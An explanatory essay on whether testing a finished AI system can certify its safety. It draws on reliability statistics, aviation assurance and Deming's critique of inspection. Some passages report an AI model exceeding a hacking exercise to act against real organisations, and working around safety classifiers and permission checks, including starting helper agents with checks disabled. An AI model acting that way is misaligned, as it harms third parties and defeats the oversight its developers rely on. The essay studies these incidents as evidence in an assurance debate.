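# Can testing a finished AI system certify that it is safe?

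## What it means to certify a finished AI system

Certifying an AI system means vouching, on stated evidence, that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate in a stated use. Developers of large AI models train a model first and test it for safety afterwards, so most of the evidence they can offer comes from post-hoc evaluation, which is any examination of an already built or trained system. The most common kind is the behavioural evaluation, or eval, in which testers give the model inputs and judge what it says or does. Engineers who build flight controls and reactor shutdown systems also test their work, but they do not base their safety claims on tests alone, and some of them doubt that tests alone can support such a claim for AI.

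When the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving users and going along with misuse. Customers were already using the model in late July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set it a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with the open internet available and some safety filters off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI as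 counting 19 such instances in total, in 122 attempts on two exercises, and saying that it knew of no resulting harm.

It is hard to say whether the launch verdict was wrong, because "low" was not defined as a number that could be compared with nine runs in 43, and because ordinary customers do not use the model with its filters off. The conclusions anyone can draw about a model that has passed its tests depend on what was originally claimed.

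### How a large model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after every prediction to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the training data for those models as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

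Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text its developers don't want it to produce. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training, typically by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for better ones until it acts as an assistant. Along the way they save checkpoints, versions of the model at one point in its training, and test several of them. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide a dangerous skill. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself and brings in outside testers for some. It then judges the risk, decides whether to release the model, and publishes the results in a system card.

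No one ever writes down what the model will do. The closest thing to a specification in the process is a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which sets out the values that post-training aims at. An engineering specification is exact enough for a second person to check the finished product against it, part by part. The constitution is far less exact than that, and no one derives the model's weights from its sentences.

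The simplest reason is that nobody could write such a specification. If developers could list the rules that separate helpful answers from harmful ones in every possible conversation, they could program those rules instead of training a model. Developers train models because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one. Training adds another difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that machine learning develops behaviour experimentally, over a limited set of examples, and leaves the inner workings opaque to the people who need to understand them.

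Traditional safety engineering often follows the V-model. Engineers work down one arm of the V, breaking the requirements for the whole system into smaller and smaller requirements for its parts. They then work up the other arm, checking the parts and joining them, with tests at each level. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) reports the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic and not rigorous. A trained model has aims at the top and weights at the bottom, but no chain of smaller requirements between them.

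The contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate, though. Shaw, who has worked on software engineering for decades, says that real specifications are usually incomplete and keep changing, and that clients never think to mention much of what they need. Programmers mostly work until the result is good enough. In her view, this creates a duty to decide, for each application, how much confidence each important property requires.

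### The four parts of a certificate

Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the field that assures aircraft and nuclear plants, reserve the word "assurance" for "a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound". They add that much good work on making AI more reliable does not meet this standard. A complete claim of this kind specifies a harm, a use, a failure rate and a level of confidence.

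Suppose an electricity company wants an assistant to answer questions about bills. A certificate might state, with 95% confidence, that the assistant will reveal another customer's details in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations when customers ask about their own bills on the company's website. This certificate would not cover bad advice about a fallen power line, because that is a different harm. If the company then lets the assistant issue refunds, the use has changed and the old evidence may not apply.

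People easily confuse the rate with the confidence. The rate is a fact about the assistant in its setting, while the confidence describes the evidence and can change even if the assistant doesn't.

Anthropic's published verdicts use one word to express both the level of risk and the company's confidence in its assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". In August the company raised its assessment to "low". The system card for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell how much of it reflects risk and how much reflects doubt. The same ambiguity affects the supporting claims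 in the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which range from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely".

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's next system card in November. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, and he thinks such judgements mostly lead to good decisions. He also called them "a function of vibes" and asked what test score would have changed the answer on biological weapons. An honest "low" is better than a number that nobody can support. But later experience can hardly refute an adjective the way it can refute a rate, so these verdicts are not certificates in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

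A safety certificate must specify the use as carefully as the failure rate. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains this arrangement for the latest pair. Knowing how often Fable helps an attacker tells us little about how often Mythos would. For harms like this, it only makes sense to certify a model together with particular safeguards and particular users.

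### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, while validation means checking whether those requirements are the right ones, so that a system that meets them will be safe where people use it.

Shaw retells an example that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson published about forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and its program was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The plant's engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that let in more catalyst, so the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated. The program would have passed every check against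 the programmers' reading of the requirement.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can, in principle, verify a system with perfect accuracy, because they can compare it with its requirements. Validation can't be as certain, because it starts from hazard analysis, the systematic search for circumstances in which a system could lead to harm, and that search depends on experience and imagination. In one established method, analysts ask what might happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, they may also have to ask what happens if the output is a lie, or biased, or offensive. Analysts must also write down their assumptions about the system's surroundings, because mistakes are often in those assumptions.

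Both questions apply to an eval. Its scoring rules serve as the requirements, and the score measures how well the model met them. Validation checks whether the rules track the harm. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening. An automatic grader applies five criteria to each of ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one of the ten. That score is clear, but Anthropic warns that the grader may reject some workable designs and pass others that would never produce a functioning virus. The company increasingly doubts that the results are very informative about biological viability, and it plans to retire the test.

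### How rare is rare enough

Bloomfield and Rushby assign rough failure rates to "weak", "modest" and "strong", and add a higher level for the most serious risks. The last column of the table is simple arithmetic for a hypothetical service that handles a billion requests a day.

| Assurance | Failure rate | What it might suit | Failures at a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | Lower levels of existing industrial standards | A million a day |
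| Modest | 1 in a million | Lower levels of existing industrial standards | A thousand a day |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | Fatal accidents in aircraft and cars | One a day |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | Existential risk from AI | One in about three years |

The aircraft figure comes from aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure in a billion hours. The argument for cars relies on public opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that with about 3,200 road deaths a year in Germany, even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. By that standard, a tenfold improvement on human drivers is not enough, and a target a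 hundred or a thousand times better would be as strict as the aircraft figures or stricter.

The figure for existential risk has no comparable basis. Bloomfield and Rushby offer it as something one "might say", and they call all of these allocations speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are running, how people use them and how much harm a failure does. The units also vary. Failures per hour of flight are not equivalent to failures per request, and an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one request. The scale still helps show how much the demands differ. A weak guarantee may be enough for an assistant that recommends films. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly argue that testing alone cannot reach the upper levels, because the number of tests becomes impossibly large.

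Anthropic publishes one rate that can be compared with the table. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is fewer than one in 10,000, which falls between weak and modest in the table. But this is an observed frequency, and it covers only the incidents that the monitoring caught in one company's internal work. To turn it into a certificate, Anthropic would need to say how many incidents the monitoring misses and why other users' work should resemble its own.

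### Finding faults and certifying their absence

Verification needs a requirement to check against, so some critics of current practice argue that calling a language model "safe" has no meaning yet. A lifting chain has a rated load and a temperature range, so an inspector can hang the load on it and see whether it passes for that job. Without a specified load and job, the inspector has nothing to check. These critics see a general-purpose model as like an unrated chain. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tests for known kinds of failure, but no one has specified which uses the model is fit for and which are off limits. Until someone does, the critics argue, exploring the model's safety is meaningless, and a developer who releases it to the public is releasing an unsafe model.

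This goes too far in at least one respect. A chain without a load rating is as strong as the same chain with one, but its user lacks a good reason to rely on it. People also recognise many harms without a written standard. A model that readily helps a stranger make a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not it has been certified. If skilled testers try hard to get that help and fail, that is some evidence that the help is hard to get.

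The critics can reply that testers who know what they are looking for already have a standard, if only an informal one. That seems right, and it leaves a more modest claim that is hard to deny, which is that nobody can vouch for a system's safety in some respect without an idea of what being unsafe in that respect would look like. The complaint then applies to developers who call a model safe without ever saying what they were worried about, but not to evals as such.

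An informal standard is enough for finding faults. One bad run proves that a fault exists, and AISI needed no agreed definition of safety to see that attempts against real organisations were outside the exercise. But a certificate that faults are absent, or rarer than some bound, has to cover all the inputs that users will bring, and a passed test only shows how the system handled the input that the testers tried. Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a way of getting past a model's safeguards. This wording carefully limits the claim to what the search found. How reassuring it is depends on how many jailbreaks are possible and what share of them the searchers tried, and neither is known because nobody has a list of possible jailbreaks.

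Searching for faults is still worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by the safety researcher Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even when the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. A developer can make an AI model much safer by testing and fixing it, yet still be unable to say how safe it is.

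## Deming's argument against inspecting at the end of the line

Manufacturers argued about the value of testing finished goods long before language models existed. The most famous critic was W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese engineers and managers in 1950. In the 1980s he gave American managers fourteen points of advice in *Out of the Crisis*, published in Spanish as *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (Deming, 1989). His third point, which Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* reproduces, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." He said managers should build quality into the product from the start, so that mass inspection is unnecessary.

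Deming attributed the shorter version, "You can not inspect quality into a product," to Harold Dodge, as Hunter points out in *Inspection is too late*, though people often credit Deming himself. Dodge designed inspections for a living. He worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories from 1917 to 1958 and, according to ASQ's *Harold F. Dodge*, originated acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests some items from a delivery and uses the result to decide what to do with the rest. In a 1944 book of sampling tables, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Harold F. Dodge*, he and Harry Romig wrote that manufacturers control quality most efficiently "by getting at causes".

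### Too late, ineffective, costly

In a passage that the Deming Institute quotes, Deming called inspection to improve quality "too late, ineffective, costly". It is too late because a part is already good or bad when the inspector picks it up. The inspector can scrap a bad part or send it for repair, but neither fixes the worn tool or poor material that caused the fault, so the next part may well have the same fault.

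The factory also pays to make the bad part, find it and repair it. Deming describes how parts pile up awaiting repair until the assembly line runs short, and then workers use them unrepaired. He also met a brewer who was paying for defective cans through the price of the good ones, and again whenever a bad can stopped production. The brewer thought the defective cans cost him nothing because the supplier replaced them for free.

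Inspectors miss things, too. They get bored and tired, and they disagree with each other about the same part. Adding more inspectors can let more defects through. One inspector told Deming about a critical part that needed five signatures. He inspected the part only if he was the first to sign, and otherwise assumed that the first signer had inspected it. A printing firm had eleven people read every proof and still got complaints about errors, because each reader relied on the other ten.

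Deming instead wanted attention to the whole process. His 1950 definition of quality control, which he repeated in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), covers the use of statistical methods "in all stages of production, maintenance, and service". The main tool was the control chart. Workers measure a few items at regular intervals, perhaps four in a row 25 times a day, and plot the results against limits calculated from the ordinary variation of the process. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause, such as a damaged tool, that someone should find. If the points stay inside, the process is stable, but it may still be bad. A machine that steadily produces 3% scrap needs better materials or a different design, and only managers can provide those.

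Deming opposed relying on inspection to catch bad items before they reached customers. He still wanted factories to examine their products, because control charts require measurements. Hunter explains that inspection remains useful for learning whether a process has changed and whether an attempted improvement has worked.

Deming sometimes took his preference for prevention over inspection quite far. He described a government office where typing errors in car ownership documents cost the state a million dollars a year. The supervisor had found a $10,000 program that would flag inconsistent entries as the typists made them. Deming would have redesigned the forms and trained the typists first, and bought the program only after the typists no longer needed it. This would have dealt with the causes, but in the meantime it would have let through errors that the program could have stopped.

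### The all-or-none rule

Deming also worked out when inspecting every part saves money for a factory that buys parts and builds them into a larger product. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the extra cost of letting a defective part through, which includes taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the assumptions: the calculation covers one kind of part at a time, the factory tests the final product before it leaves, a defective part always makes the product fail and a good part never does, and replacements are available. Someone has to replace a defective part whether or not the factory inspects, so that cost cancels out.

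Inspecting every part costs k1 per part. Inspecting none costs p × k2 per part on average, because a share p of the parts will each cause k2 in damage. Inspecting every part is therefore cheaper when p is greater than k1/k2, and inspecting none is cheaper when p is lower.

The rule is all or none because inspecting only some of the parts never costs less, on average, than the cheaper of those two options. If the factory inspects a fraction f of the parts, chosen at random, the average cost is f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2. As f goes from zero to one, this cost moves in a straight line from the cost of no inspection to the cost of full inspection, and the lowest point on a sloping line is always at one end.

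Deming applied the rule to a television manufacturer that tested every incoming chip for 30 cents. Repairing a set with a bad chip cost $30, so inspection would pay only if more than one chip in 100 was bad. Only about 1.5 in 10,000 were, so the factory was wasting almost $18 on each 60-chip set. In another example, a bank could check a transaction for 25 cents or pay $500 to correct a mistake later. The break-even rate was one error in 2,000, and the clerks made at least one in 1,000, so the bank needed to check every transaction.

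If k1 is 1 and k2 is 10,000, the break-even rate is one defect in 10,000. Even a process that produces only one defect in 1,000 would cost 10 per item without inspection, against 1 for checking. The more damage a defect does, the lower the defect rate must be before skipping inspection saves money. It is therefore a mistake to read Deming's third point as advice to test dangerous products less.

The rule assumes that inspection catches every defect, which Deming did not believe. He thought someone checking clerical work might find half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If inspection catches only a share d of the defects, p × (1 − d) get through. The table uses the same costs and sets d at 0.9.

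| Defect rate before inspection | Cost per item, inspecting nothing | Cost per item, inspecting everything | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1 in a million |

In the first row, inspection costs 1 and prevents damage worth 90, so it is well worth doing. But one item in 1,000 is still bad, which is only the "weak" level on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale. To get from one defect in 100 to one in a million by inspection alone, the inspectors would have to catch 99.99% of the defects. Deming's rule is a test of whether inspection is worth its cost, not of whether the remaining defects are tolerable.

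The rule also needs a value for k2, which is often a guess. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula logically unimpeachable but says that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of the cost and is hard to quantify. Deming also said that nobody could estimate the business lost through an unhappy customer. The cost of a death or a major cyberattack is far harder to estimate. Choosing a high enough k2 makes the rule require inspection at any defect rate that a real process achieves.

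Sometimes p is unknown as well, because quality swings unpredictably from one delivery to the next. Deming then recommended rules from Joyce Orsini's doctoral thesis. Under these rules, a manufacturer inspects everything if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, and nothing if k2 is less than ten times k1. In between, it tests 200 items and checks all the rest if any are bad. The ratio in the table is 10,000, so a manufacturer that cannot predict its defect rate should inspect everything.

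### Where full inspection stayed

Deming made an exception for products whose defects are "inevitable but intolerable", which Baudin (2012) discusses in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*. Complex integrated circuits were one example. Nobody knew how to make every chip work, so manufacturers had to separate the good ones from the bad. Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, says that this was still true in 2012 and that the exception had become much more important to the economy. He also criticises Deming for treating inspection and testing as the same thing. Human inspectors get bored, but properly calibrated automatic test equipment gives consistent results. Whether those results are relevant depends on the people who program it.

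Deming's other example was paperwork at banks and insurers, where he advised having two people do critical calculations separately and a machine compare their answers. If each person makes one mistake in 1,000, he expected far fewer than one error in a million to survive, because both would have to make the same mistake. The eleven proofreaders failed because they relied on each other, but redundant checking can work very well if the checkers are independent.

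The chip engineer Bob Pease made the strongest case for testing in Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* (1994). His company, National Semiconductor, tested each chip on the silicon wafer and again after packaging. About four in a million of its cheap amplifier chips reached customers with a fault, compared with roughly 800 in a million for some of the best amplifiers it had sold ten years earlier. Pease credited better tests for the improvement. He also pointed out that only 10 to 40% of large processor chips might work when they come off the production line, but the ones that pass the tests are perfectly good. He asked how a manufacturer that did no tests would know that its quality was high.

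His account is partly consistent with Deming's argument. Pease says that test results also showed engineers what was going wrong, so they could correct the design or the manufacturing. Baudin describes a similar use of inspection at car companies, which took up Deming's third point in the 1980s. They kept inspecting, but mainly to control the process and learn from it, and less to filter out bad units.

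In 1985 the inspection specialist Emmanuel Papadakis compared Deming's rule with several cases from manufacturing. He found that practice followed the rule and that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they no longer needed full inspection. In several of the cases they had not managed this over a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. His analysis assumed that the factories already monitored production with control charts, so they had not simply ignored Deming's advice.

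### Applying the argument to AI

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 essay on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, applies Deming's third point to AI. Its writer, whose team develops AI safety technology, argues that developers can release a model to hundreds of millions of people within months, and that those people will bring prompts no tester imagined. An engineer can see a cracked weld, but even a model's developers can barely read the internal state behind a bad answer. The writer concludes that red-teaming, evals and output filters are necessary but cannot be sufficient, because they deal with failures after the causes are in place.

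The point about unimagined prompts is good, but the essay uses the word "inspection" too broadly. It counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as inspection, although developers use this method to train the model on people's ratings of its answers. This training changes the model's weights, so it is more like a stage of production in a factory. The essay also treats MCAS, the flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, as a patch at the inspection stage, although it was part of the aircraft's design. If every late correction counts as inspection, the argument shows only that early corrections are better than late ones.

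The essay also promotes ATLAS, a system the writer's team is developing. ATLAS is supposed to stabilise a model's internal state during training and correct it during use, so that failures never form. The writer predicts that organisations with such technology will have models that are "architecturally incapable" of the failures that red-teamers look for. The essay defers the technical details and gives no results. A sceptical customer would have to ask Pease's question, and the obvious way to answer it would be to test a model with ATLAS against one without it.

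In a reply below the essay in April 2026, Remy Wehrung agreed that evals and red-teaming detect failures without preventing them, but he doubted that better design would replace them. He noted that aviation also offers examples of rigorous design, redundancy and certification producing very safe systems. In his view, mature high-stakes industries tend to combine guarantees from design with monitoring during use and oversight afterwards. He gave little evidence for this either, but his position is closer to the practice of Deming, who kept inspection for information and for defects that nobody could prevent.

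One writer uses Deming's slogan to argue for less reliance on red-teaming, but Bosch uses it to argue for more. In *You Cannot Inspect an AI System Into Trustworthiness*, Bosch uses "inspection" to mean reading a system's documents and scores, and proposes running trials and attacking the system to see what it does. Bosch compares this with medicine, where nobody certifies a drug by reading its molecular formula.

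### Every copy has the same faults

The comparison with factories has a more basic problem. An inspector looks for bad chips because chips from one production line differ, but copies of a language model have identical weights. If a user can trick one copy into revealing another customer's details, the same trick could work on every copy that runs with the same settings and safeguards, so testing a second copy adds almost no information. Deming recognised a similar limit to his theory, using the example of a tank of well-stirred methanol. A scoop from the top is almost identical to a scoop from the bottom, so it makes no sense to sort good scoops from bad.

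Users bring a model different questions, documents and tools, and the model may handle some of these situations safely and others badly. AI testers therefore sample situations instead of items, and p becomes the share of situations in real use that lead to a harmful failure. That share depends on the operational profile, which describes what situations arise in use and how often each occurs.

Sampling is harder for an AI tester than for a chip inspector. An inspector who picks chips at random from a delivery gets a fair sample without knowing anything about chips. Next year's conversations with an AI system don't exist yet, so the tester has to write prompts or collect old ones, and these represent future use only to the extent that the tester has guessed correctly. Even with a perfect sample, testing couldn't measure very low failure rates, since Deming held that no amount of inspecting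 finished products could measure a few failures in a billion.

The closest equivalent of full inspection is checking every answer that a model gives in use. The checker can be a person or a guard, which is a separate, simpler component that checks or limits what the model does. Deming's rule applies almost unchanged, with k1 as the cost of checking an answer and k2 as the harm from a bad one. Anand concludes in *retire the verify button* that a company shouldn't stop checking until it knows how often the system is wrong. Even then, it would still need to check a sample of answers, because p, the share of bad answers, can rise when users start asking for different things, even if the model stays the same.

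Tests before release are more like tests of a design. Rafael Aguayo, who wrote a book about Deming, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger in a passage quoted in Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*. The shuttle's rubber O-rings met their specifications, so no inspector would have rejected them, but rings of that kind tended to fail in extreme cold. Aguayo takes this as proof that inspection cannot improve a design. The example also suggests that an engineer could have learned something about all the rings by chilling one of them.

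An eval can do the same for a model. One failure reveals a weakness that every copy shares, and if the developer retrains the model before release, every copy gets the correction. Deming's objection that inspection comes too late is therefore much weaker against an eval whose results feed back into training, and checks during training are the closest thing in AI to his own remedy. The objection still applies when a developer only blocks the prompt that caused the failure, or trains the model on that one example until it passes. Like repairing a defective product in a factory, this may fix the one case without fixing its cause.

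Identical copies also make a missed fault more dangerous. A bad chip that gets past the inspector reaches one customer, but a fault that gets past an eval reaches every user on the day of release, and the first person to find it can tell others how to trigger it. The developer also has more trouble estimating d, which now means the share of faults that testing finds. A television factory can count the bad chips its inspectors missed when it tests the finished sets. An AI developer has to wait for users to run into the missed faults, and an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

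## How much safety a record of passed tests can show

Suppose a tester can sample fairly from the situations that users will bring. The tester puts the electricity company's billing assistant through 1,000 conversations, and it never reveals another customer's details. Its failure rate might be zero, but it could also be one in 5,000, since an assistant with that rate would get through 1,000 conversations without a failure 82% of the time. A clean record makes high failure rates unlikely but doesn't rule out low ones.

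### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate, and suppose the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs so many tests that a system this bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

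(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n must be about 3/p. Supporting the billing assistant's certificate of fewer than one leak in 100,000 conversations would therefore take about 300,000 clean conversations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Time at one test a second |
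|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

The 95% means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that probability, the tester has to say how plausible each failure rate was before the tests began.

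A single failure only raises the number of tests needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. But developers usually repair the system after a failure, and the earlier tests then describe a system that no longer exists. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time again.

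### Even odds

A manager who has watched n tests pass may want to know whether the next n will pass too. To answer this, assume the tester starts out knowing nothing and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n passes, a rate of p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, so high rates fade quickly. The chance that the next m tests all pass is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ under those weights:

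∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half. After a thousand passed tests, the chance of passing another thousand in a row is therefore about even. The chance of passing every further test stays above 95% only for about the next 50.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for running time. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is 50% when t equals t₀. An observer who starts out more optimistic will calculate a higher chance, but that conclusion depends on whether the optimism is justified.

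### Testing for a hundred thousand years

The aircraft target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, by the even-odds rule, a test would have to run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running side by side, it would still take more than a century.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

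Butler and Finelli also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the aircraft target sooner. In data from six programs, the failure rate dropped by a roughly constant factor with each bug removed, and they assumed that this would continue down to the target. Even so, the wait for the last bug alone came to between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing tends to find the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

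They concluded that better statistics could not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. A team might build a system that meets the aircraft target and have no way of knowing it until the system had been in use for a very long time. British nuclear guidelines of the period therefore did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) gives about the same figure as the practical limit for measuring failure rates with random tests, and mentions that engineers had tested a reactor's protection system this way.

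### What knowledge of the design adds

The safety record of certified aircraft suggests that the certifiers are doing something right. Engineers examine the design and construction of the software until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none, and tests add to that evidence. Rushby describes such software as "possibly perfect". He imagines all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job with comparable methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail.

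Bayesian statistics can combine this belief with test results, but the usual method requires an assessor to say how plausible every possible failure rate is. Zhao and colleagues warn that people end up inventing most of these details, which can determine the answer when the tests contain few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 95% confidence that the software has no faults, and the rest is filled in with the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that statement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that with 95% prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

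Most of the confidence behind this tenfold gain comes from knowing the design. With a uniform prior, the chance that n clean hours will be followed by another 10n is about one in 11. For an assessor who was 95% sure before the first test that the program is faultless, the chance is at least 96%, even on the worst assumption about the other 5%. The tests therefore add only about one percentage point to this assessor's confidence over the long horizon, and nearly four over the next n hours.

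That makes the method hard to apply to a language model. Nobody can claim 95% confidence that such a model has no faults, since anyone who uses one for long sees it make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, accept that most established ways of earning prior confidence don't work for machine learning. They suggest getting it from a separate, simpler safety component, such as one that stops the car. An assessor could also start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but the result would also be weaker.

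Early use can supply further evidence, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft will fly in the first year, so a manufacturer may at first need confidence in just 100,000 hours of flight, not a billion. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. A safe first year then supports a larger fleet in the second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, in which conservative predictions of failure-free driving determine how fast a staged rollout proceeds.

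Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. The even-odds rule supports him, because a company with no prior knowledge that keeps doubling its total experience is roughly tossing a coin each time. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the design. They agree with him that the first users bear more risk than later ones, but reply that the risk is tolerable at every stage. An AI company that releases a model to a small group and then to everyone seems closer to the version Koopman rejects.

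### Millions of cheap tests

Language models are much faster to test than aircraft. Aircraft build up flight hours in real time, but a chatbot can answer a test question in seconds, and thousands of copies can work at once. At 1,000 tests a second, a developer could run 3 million tests in 50 minutes and 3 billion in five weeks.

Butler and Finelli allowed that testers could demonstrate the aircraft-level failure rate in 1.3 years for a system that receives only one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. This didn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but it fits a chatbot fairly well. They cautioned that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

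Runs on this scale are already practical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If that many independent tests all passed, they would support an upper bound of about 2.3 failures in a million. "Weak" assurance on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale therefore takes little computing time, and "modest" assurance is achievable. This may well be enough for a billing assistant.

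However, popular services handle tasks even faster than testers do. At 100 million tasks a day, the entire run of 3 million tests equals 43 minutes of use, and a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures a day. A company can tolerate 100 confusing bills a day but not 100 deleted hospital databases, so a test record that is ample for one kind of harm can be nearly worthless for another.

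Cheap computing does not remove the other limits either. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing could show. But they wrote that once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, doubts about the test equipment and about whether each result is judged correctly matter more.

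### Where language models strain the arithmetic

The 3/p rule assumes that the tests come from the operational profile, that the judge of each answer is reliable, that the tests are independent, and that nothing changes afterwards. It also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such conditions very demanding even for ordinary software with a target of one failure in 1,000.

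Most safety evals don't try to follow the operational profile. Testers choose hard or hostile prompts because those find more faults, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how the system behaves in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues instead sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would reply badly after release.

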